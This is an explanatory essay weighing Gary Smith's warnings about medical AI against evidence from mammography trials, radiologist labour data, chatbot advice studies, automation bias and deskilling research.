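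In January 2020 Google researchers reported in Nature that a deep learning system beat radiologists at reading mammograms. On past mammograms from the United States, it reduced false alarms by 5.7 percentage points and missed cancers by 9.4 points. On British ones, the reductions were 1.2 and 2.7 points. Other scientists objected that Google had not released the code they needed to check the work. Wired's *Artificial Intelligence Makes Bad Medicine Even Worse* objected that the system was learning to excel at "a deeply flawed medical intervention". Screening finds some cancers that would never have harmed the patient, so finding more cancers doesn't always benefit patients.

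Both the old software and Google's had looked good in tests, but that did not show how well AI would work with real patients. The best evidence so far comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to one of two ways of reading their mammograms. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram, as is usual in Europe. In the other group, an AI system first scored each mammogram for risk from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist read the mammograms that scored up to 9, and two read those that scored 10.

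Radiologists working with the AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the control group, with 44% fewer readings. The rate of false alarms hardly changed. Results published in 2026 partly answer Wired's worry. With AI, 1.55 cancers per 1,000 women were found between screenings, compared with 1.76 without it. These are often cancers that screening missed. The difference could be chance, but the results are evidence against the fear that AI saved work by missing dangerous cancers. It is still unknown whether fewer women will die.

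MASAI is evidence against Smith's view that such software is too fragile to rely on. But it is poor evidence for dropping the radiologist, because a radiologist read every mammogram in the trial. The trial saved work by reducing the number of second readings. In the United States one radiologist usually reads each mammogram, so the same arrangement would save almost no readings there.

Other results are less impressive. In 2026 *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* surveyed 65 radiologists who read scans remotely with the help of a program that looks for brain bleeds. Only 12 thought its false alarms were rare enough to be acceptable, and only 2 said they would trust it when it contradicted their first impression. These are the opinions of people who use the program, not measurements of its accuracy.

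So Hinton's claim about images has come partly true, a bit late. AI matches or beats radiologists on several specific tasks, but not yet across the whole range of what they read.

### More work, more pay and more radiologists

Hinton's claim about jobs has failed by either of his deadlines. *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) cites an estimate that the number of active US radiologists has grown by about 10% in ten years. Their average pay reached $571,000 in 2025, up 9% in a year. In May 2026 there were 7,469 job postings, and 1,470 had been open for more than 60 days. American training programs offered a record 1,208 places in 2025. The Mayo Clinic uses more than 250 AI models across its departments, yet its radiology staff has grown by 55% since Hinton's forecast, to over 400.

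If hospitals had taken Hinton's advice, the shortage would be much worse. Training often takes five or six years, so trainees turned away in 2016 would otherwise have qualified by about 2022.

Radiologists have adopted AI at about the pace the 2020 survey suggested. A third of them used it then, and about 20% of the rest wanted to start within five years, which would bring the total to roughly 46% (33 + 0.20 × 67). Works in Progress cites a 2024 estimate of 48%. Regular use is lower. Issue Number One's *AI promised productivity gains for radiologists* (2026) puts it at around 30% of US radiologists in 2025, and *Conditional Acceptance and the Optimism–Knowledge Gap* reports that 36% of 232 radiologists surveyed in Lombardy, Italy, in 2024 used AI daily. The 2020 survey pointed to substantial growth, although Smith and Funk presented it as a sign of stagnation.

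Radiologists give very different accounts of how much time AI saves. A Mayo radiologist told Lohr that a tool for measuring kidneys saves her 15 to 30 minutes per examination. A radiologist in Rochester Beacon's *Radiology in the age of AI* (2026) puts the overall gain at about 5%. Another, in Michigan, told Issue Number One that AI adds to his work because he has to check its output.

### Why radiologists kept their jobs

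Smith's explanation, poor performance, accounts for some of this, but the more important weakness today may be how little each program covers. Most look for one finding in one type of image, and each needs its own FDA approval, which can cost more than $1 million according to *Premature Autopsy* in The Pennsylvania Gazette. The magazine gives the example of a patient with unexplained weight loss who has an abdominal CT scan. The radiologist has to consider hundreds of possible causes, so a hospital can't replace them with a program that checks for only one.

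The law would protect radiologists even from a much better program. Medicare and Medicaid, the main public insurers in the United States, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading. *Radiology Automation Does Not Generalize to Other Jobs* argues that this makes radiology a poor guide to what AI will do to other work, because a competitor who replaced the radiologist with a machine would still have to pay a radiologist and would probably face lawsuits. Some malpractice insurance contracts also exclude any diagnosis that software makes on its own, since one faulty program could harm many patients at once.

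These rules are partly about performance. To win approval for software that works without a doctor, a company must show the FDA that the software will refuse images it can't handle, such as blurred ones or those from an unusual scanner. IDx-DR, which checks photographs of the eye for damage from diabetes, is one of the few products approved this way. It accepts only adults who haven't already been diagnosed with such damage, and it refers the patient to a specialist if the pictures are poor. The FDA is in effect guarding against distribution shift, so the problem that worried Smith is part of the reason the law is so strict.

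Some people now want to let AI read certain scans alone, mainly to cut costs and reach more patients. AuntMinnie's *Replacing radiologists doesn’t remove risk* argues that this could lower the standard of care, that patients mostly prefer AI as a second reader, and that nobody has settled who is responsible for its mistakes. The concern about standards matters less where scans would otherwise go unread. For ordinary hospitals, I think accountability is the hardest of these problems, because better software doesn't solve it.

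Radiologists also do more than read scans. A 2012 study of three hospitals found that they spent only 36% of their time interpreting images, and the rest on work such as supervising examinations, advising other doctors and teaching. This other work can't fully explain why the job survives, though economists often cite it as the reason. If AI took over all the reading and nothing else changed, hospitals would need only 64% as many radiologists. To keep everyone employed, demand for their other work would have to rise by 56% (1/0.64 = 1.56). The 36% may be too low for a typical radiologist, because the study's total included meals, as well as hands-on procedures that many radiologists don't perform. If reading takes half of the working day, demand for the other work would have to double.

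An increase of that size is possible. When hospitals replaced film with digital images in the early 2000s, one in Vancouver found that its radiologists became 27% more productive with plain X-rays and 98% more productive with CT scans. It laid nobody off. Faster results made doctors order more scans, and imaging per insured American rose by 60% between 2000 and 2008. Hinton now calls health care "elastic" in this sense. Radiologists' caseloads rose by another 25% between 2018 and early 2025, so they already had more work than they could do when AI arrived.

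Smith was right about the jobs, and Hinton was wrong. But Smith expected radiologists to be safe because machines would read scans badly, and radiologists have done well even where machines read scans well. The profession's growth over the past ten years depended heavily on rising demand and on rules that require a doctor's signature, and neither depends on whether a computer understands the images. Smith also never gave a date by which he would concede he was wrong.

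## What does Smith warn about relying on algorithms in medicine, and what does the evidence show?

Smith's broadest warning, which he calls the elevator pitch for *The AI Delusion*, is that the danger isn't that computers are smarter than us but that we think they are, and so let them make decisions they shouldn't. This could be true even of a good program, since one that is right nine times in ten still does harm if nobody checks it the tenth time. Mind Matters' *What Kind of a “PhD-level Expert” Is ChatGPT 5.0?* (2025) repeats the pitch after GPT-5 gave him bad advice about a car loan, and lists health among the subjects on which people follow such advice from chatbots.

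Smith has written very little about medical chatbots. Mind Matters' list of his articles up to June 2026, *Gary Smith*, includes pieces on lawyers, mortgages and mutual funds, but none on this subject. He mostly gives medicine a single sentence. Mind Matters' *LLMs Are Bad at Good Things, Good at Bad Things* (2025) puts it first in a list of fields in which large language models (LLMs) are too unreliable to trust, because they are "ill-equipped to seek relevant details or gauge uncertainty." Mind Matters' *Large Language Models (LLMs) Are Inherently Frail and Unreliable* (2026) extends the warning to medical advice based on a test in which Google's Gemini mislabeled a possum's body parts, a task very different from clinical work. His newest article, Mind Matters' *Are AI Developers As Smart As They Are Made Out To Be?* (2026), is about the ELIZA effect, the tendency to credit a chatbot with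 intelligence and sympathy, which he thinks has affected Hinton too.

Mind Matters' *The Core Problem with Large Language Models* (2026) describes two medical cases. In the first, a man developed severe psychiatric problems after a ChatGPT session led him to replace table salt with sodium bromide. The doctors who published the case in 2025 never saw his conversation, so what ChatGPT told him is unknown. In the second, Smith says a study found that OpenAI's transcription program Whisper "often" made up phrases in records of doctors' visits. This seems to be a 2024 study by Allison Koenecke and colleagues, who found invented passages in about 1% of transcripts and judged 38% of those passages harmful. However, their recordings came from a research collection on speech disorders, not from doctors' visits.

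### An age of 80 typed as 8

His March 2021 article gives examples of data-entry errors, such as typing an age of 80 as 8 or ticking "male" for a woman. According to Mind Matters, a doctor will notice these mistakes but a program won't, because it has "no idea what age and sex mean".

He illustrates this with British hospital records, in which about 1,600 adults over 30 a year seemed to attend child psychiatry clinics, and thousands of men seemed to use maternity services. Smith calls these "clearly clerical errors". His source is a humorous letter to the BMJ by four doctors at a London hospital, *The importance of knowing context of hospital episode statistics* (Brennan, Watson and colleagues, 2012). The doctors only suspect that the numbers "may, at least partly, reflect data errors", some caused by similar codes for different specialties. Smith also mentions women having vasectomies, but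 the letter does not. Three weeks later the head of the statistics program replied in *The riddle of the male obstetric patients* (Roebuck, 2012), and declared the riddle solved. Some of the male patients may have been newborn boys.

A newer study provides a better example for Smith's argument than his own. In *Pregnancy-Related Clinical Codes in Unlikely Populations in Primary Care*, Curtis, Inglesby and colleagues (2026) searched the family doctor records of 47 million patients in England. Between 1 and 4 men in every 10,000 had a recent code for pregnancy or birth. In practices using one of the two main record systems, the most common such code among men was "knee presentation", which means a baby is being born knee first. Curtis and colleagues think some practices had added it to their templates for patients with knee problems. Use of the code across England more than doubled between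 2020/21 and 2024/25, to 9,350 times a year.

A doctor would certainly notice a record that listed a man as pregnant but, as with Watson's bleeding patient, a simple rule would be enough to catch the error, in this case one that no male patient should have a pregnancy code. A statistical program could flag an eight-year-old who takes osteoporosis drugs because that combination is so rare. Neither the rule nor the program can catch a plausible error, such as an age of 53 typed as 35. A doctor catches that error by looking at the patient, so the doctor's advantage here comes from being in the room as much as from understanding the words. Lee Schwamm, a stroke specialist, makes a similar point in The New York Times' *A.I. Is Making Doctors Answer a Question* (2026), where he describes reading subtle signs that are "almost never written down."

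LLMs can find clerical errors when asked to look for them. In 2024 Roman Gertz and colleagues put 150 errors into radiology reports, including confusions of left and right. GPT-4 found 124 of them (83%), about as many as most of the radiologists did. LLMs do much worse without such a request. Mahmud Omar, Eyal Klang and colleagues (2025) gave six models 300 short patient cases, each containing one invented test, sign or disease. The models accepted the invented detail and elaborated on it in 50% to 82% of cases, depending on the model and settings. Warning GPT-4o in the prompt that some details might be wrong lowered its rate from 53% to 23%. Smith is therefore right that a hospital shouldn't assume such programs will catch these errors, though he is wrong that they can't.

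### Bills, papers and patients with several diseases

Smith also complains that electronic medical records serve billing more than care. He cites a survey in which emergency doctors needed six clicks to order an aspirin and spent more than four hours of a ten-hour shift entering data. He says doctors know that some entries are there to satisfy an insurer, but a program processes them as if they were accurate.

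The best evidence for this is a case Smith doesn't mention. In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined a program that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care. It predicted patients' future costs and used these as a measure of how ill they were. Less money is spent on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the program ranked Black patients too low. Correcting this would have raised their share of the patients chosen from 17.7% to 46.5%. The program predicted costs quite accurately, but people had made the mistake of choosing cost as the measure of illness.

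Like Watson, the newer model GPT-4o mini has had trouble with research papers of uneven quality. Mike Thelwall and colleagues (2025) asked it to assess 217 papers that had been retracted or seriously questioned, 30 times each. None of the 6,510 replies mentioned the retractions or concerns. A program that looked up each paper in a database of retractions would catch most of them, but it could not identify a bad paper that nobody had yet challenged.

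Smith argues that patients with several diseases are hard for programs because the studies the programs rely on mostly cover patients with one disease and one drug. But doctors rely on the same studies. In 2005 Cynthia Boyd and colleagues applied the standard guidelines, all written by people, to an imaginary 79-year-old woman with five common conditions. She would have had to take 12 medications on a complicated schedule, and some of the advice for one disease conflicted with the advice for another. Smith has identified a real gap in medical knowledge, but it affects doctors as well as programs.

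### The diabetes program that scored 11 out of 100

In their 2021 Slate article, Smith and Funk cite a survey of clinic staff who had used an AI program for patients with diabetes. The staff gave it a median score of 11 out of 100, according to The Wire Science, and only 14% would recommend it to other clinics.

The original paper is *A lesson in implementation* by Santiago Romero-Brufau and colleagues (2020). The program picked out patients likely to have poorly controlled blood sugar and suggested what to do about it. Staff at three primary care clinics filled in 45 questionnaires before they started using it and 38 afterwards. They found many of its suggestions inappropriate or useless, which fits Smith's argument. But they also thought care had become better coordinated, because the program's lists had led them to talk about their patients. Favorable answers on coordination rose from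 11 to 21, and unfavorable ones fell from 14 to 3. Smith and Funk leave out this finding. The survey is also small, covers one product, and measures what staff thought of it rather than whether patients' blood sugar improved.

### When patients ask a chatbot

OpenAI says more than 40 million people ask ChatGPT about their health every day (Riddle, 2026, *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn*). The largest test of how such people fare is *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), published in Nature Medicine in February. Doctors helped write ten scenarios, from a common cold to a bleed on the brain. The researchers randomly assigned 1,298 people in Britain to use either a chatbot or whatever source they would normally use, then asked them what might be wrong and what they should do. The models were GPT-4o, Llama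 3 and Command R+, according to beSpacific's *Chatbots Make Terrible Doctors, New Study Finds* (2026).

When given the full scenario directly, the models named a relevant condition about 95% of the time. People using the same models did so less than 35% of the time, which was worse than the control group. The two groups did about equally well at deciding what to do next, such as calling an ambulance or staying at home. *AI medical chatbots* (Salisbury, 2026), a doctor's column in the BMJ, contrasts the 35% with ChatGPT's score of over 95% on the US medical licensing exam.

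Much of the loss came from what people typed. StatsChat (2026) describes two participants with the same brain bleed. One stressed how suddenly the headache had come on, and the chatbot told them to call an ambulance. The other left that out and got advice suited to a migraine. A doctor would have asked when the headache started. Smith had said the year before that LLMs are bad at seeking relevant details, and this is the best support for any of his claims about medical chatbots.

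According to StatsChat, there is "no barrier in principle" to a program learning to take a medical history, and Google had already trained one to do so. In a 2025 study in Nature, Google's system AMIE and 20 primary care doctors held text interviews with actors playing patients in 159 scenarios. AMIE's diagnoses were more accurate, and specialists rated it higher on 30 of 32 measures. The doctors were not used to working by text chat, which probably hurt their performance, but AMIE could not have done this well without being able to seek relevant details.

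According to Crooks and Liars (2026), OpenAI replied to the Nature Medicine study that it had since retired the version tested and that newer ones were significantly better at health questions, based on its own internal data. Researchers at Mount Sinai in New York then tested a health-focused version of ChatGPT on 60 scenarios written by clinicians. According to QOSHE's *Computation Without Consequence* (2026), it handled routine complaints and textbook emergencies well, but failed to recommend emergency care in 52% of the cases that doctors unanimously considered emergencies. New models are released faster than trials can be completed, and none of these results comes from a model of late 2026. They show what happened to people who trusted the chatbots of 2024 to early 2026, and better models may have reduced the danger since.

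### When doctors ask one

Access to GPT-4 did not clearly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning in a 2024 study by Ethan Goh and colleagues. They gave 50 American doctors up to six written cases and let a randomly chosen half use GPT-4 as well as their usual references. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 on its own scored 92%. The doctors apparently either ignored its good advice or did not know how to ask for it.

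These doctors trusted the computer too little, which is the opposite of the failure Smith warns about. In a second trial by the same group, 92 doctors answered questions about treatment rather than diagnosis. The doctors with GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher than those without it, and about as high as GPT-4 alone.

Models have outperformed doctors in other studies. In 2025 Microsoft tested a system built on OpenAI's o3 model on difficult published cases, in which it had to ask questions and order tests step by step. At its best it solved 85.5% of them, against an average of 20% for 21 experienced doctors. But the doctors could not consult books or colleagues, and general practitioners would normally send such patients to a specialist. Peter Brodeur and colleagues ran a fairer comparison, using the real, unedited records of emergency patients at a Boston hospital. With only what was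 known when the patient arrived, the o1 model gave the correct diagnosis, or one very close to it, in about two thirds of cases. Two senior doctors did so in about half. The model did better even though these records had all the faults Smith lists. However, both the model and the doctors worked only from the written records, without seeing the patients.

### Automation bias and deskilling

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) measured it by having 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists fell from 82% to 46%.

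Training doctors to use AI doesn't remove the problem. Ihsan Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course on AI. Those who received sound advice from ChatGPT scored 85% on average, while those whose advice contained deliberate errors in three of six cases scored 73%. Outside medicine, researchers have begun to call this reliance on AI "cognitive surrender", according to Slashdot's *'Cognitive Surrender' Leads AI Users To Abandon Logical Thinking, Research Finds*.

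A little algebra shows how accurate a program must be to make up for this. Suppose a doctor is right in a share d of cases when working alone, r when the program's advice is right, and w when its advice is wrong. If the program is right in a share a of cases, then the doctor who uses it is right in

a × r + (1 − a) × w

of them. This is better than working alone only if a > (d − w) / (r − w). With d = 80%, r = 95% and w = 20%, the program has to be right in more than 80% of cases before it helps at all. If the doctor is better at resisting bad advice, so that w = 60%, then 57% is enough. (This assumes that the program's mistakes don't fall mainly on the hardest cases.) Smith's warning is therefore strongest for mediocre programs and trusting users, and gets weaker as either improves.

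Deskilling, in which people lose a skill after leaving the task to a machine, takes longer to appear. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centers that had started using AI to spot adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. They looked only at colonoscopies done without the AI. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients in the three months before the centers introduced it, and in 22.4% in the three months after. Each doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

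The study was not randomized, so different patients or a heavier workload could explain part of the drop. Its results are also not evidence against the AI while it is in use, and randomized trials have generally found that it raises detection. But if the effect is real, it weakens Smith's usual safeguard, a human doctor who notices the machine's mistakes.

### The cost of refusing

Trusting a program too little can also hurt patients. MIT AgeLab's *When the Chatbot Becomes the Doctor* treats both rejecting helpful advice and following bad advice as dangers. Smith seldom considers this harm. Yet in 2023, David Newman-Toker and colleagues made a rough estimate that wrong or late diagnoses kill or permanently disable about 795,000 Americans a year. People made nearly all of those diagnoses.

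The best evidence that an LLM can reduce such errors in ordinary care comes from Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi. Its program, built on GPT-4o, checked the clinician's notes during the visit and interrupted only when it detected a possible problem. Robert Korom and colleagues (2025) compared clinicians with and without the program over 39,849 visits. Those with it made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, but there was no clear difference in whether patients felt better afterwards. OpenAI took part in the study.

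One of Smith's arguments would rule out even this kind of use. If you know the answer, he says, you don't need an LLM, and if you don't, you can't trust one. *Anti-AI Absolutism* (Mind Matters, January 2026) rejects this dilemma as too simple, though it is mainly a reply to the software developer Doug Smith, who had borrowed the dilemma from Gary Smith. People often recognize a right answer that they could not recall, and they can check one that they don't recognize. This reply works well for doctors, who may struggle to think of a rare disease that one blood test could confirm. It works less well for someone at home with a sudden headache, who may have neither the knowledge nor the time to check.

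Robert Wachter, whose book Smith quoted approvingly in 2021, takes a middle view in Scientific American. He calls it "generally healthy" that patients arrive with better questions, but he sometimes spends part of a 15-minute appointment correcting information they got from a chatbot.

### AlphaFold and the advice to start small

Smith's distrust misled him most about AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind program that predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its chemical sequence. The 2021 Slate article lists it among the disappointments of AI in health care. The Wire Science's reprint of the article quotes a structural biologist as saying that until DeepMind shares its code "nobody in the field cares", and that it is "laughable" to think protein folding has been solved.

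DeepMind published the code in July 2021. A year later it had released predicted structures for more than 200 million proteins, and in 2024 Demis Hassabis and John Jumper shared the Nobel Prize in Chemistry for the work. The biologist had a point about the word "solved", since AlphaFold predicts a protein's finished shape and does not explain how it folds. But DeepMind met the condition he had set for changing his mind. Smith and Funk used his remark as evidence that the program had failed, although independent judges had already compared its predictions with laboratory results in 2020 and found many about as accurate as experiments.

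In the same article, Smith and Funk argue that successful technologies usually begin in small, overlooked uses and spread from there, as transistors did after their early use in hearing aids and radios. They recommend the same approach for health care, with large research hospitals sharing what they learn. In 2026, Smith added that experts should train LLMs for particular jobs. His example is TurboTax, which uses an LLM to talk to customers but leaves the calculations to software that experts designed.

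Penda's program fits this advice well because it has one limited job and leaves the decision to the clinician. But even a limited use needs checking. In 2021, Smith and Funk praise Nuance, whose software transcribes doctors' speech, as a modest success. Five years later, Smith warns about invented phrases in the output of a program that does the same job.
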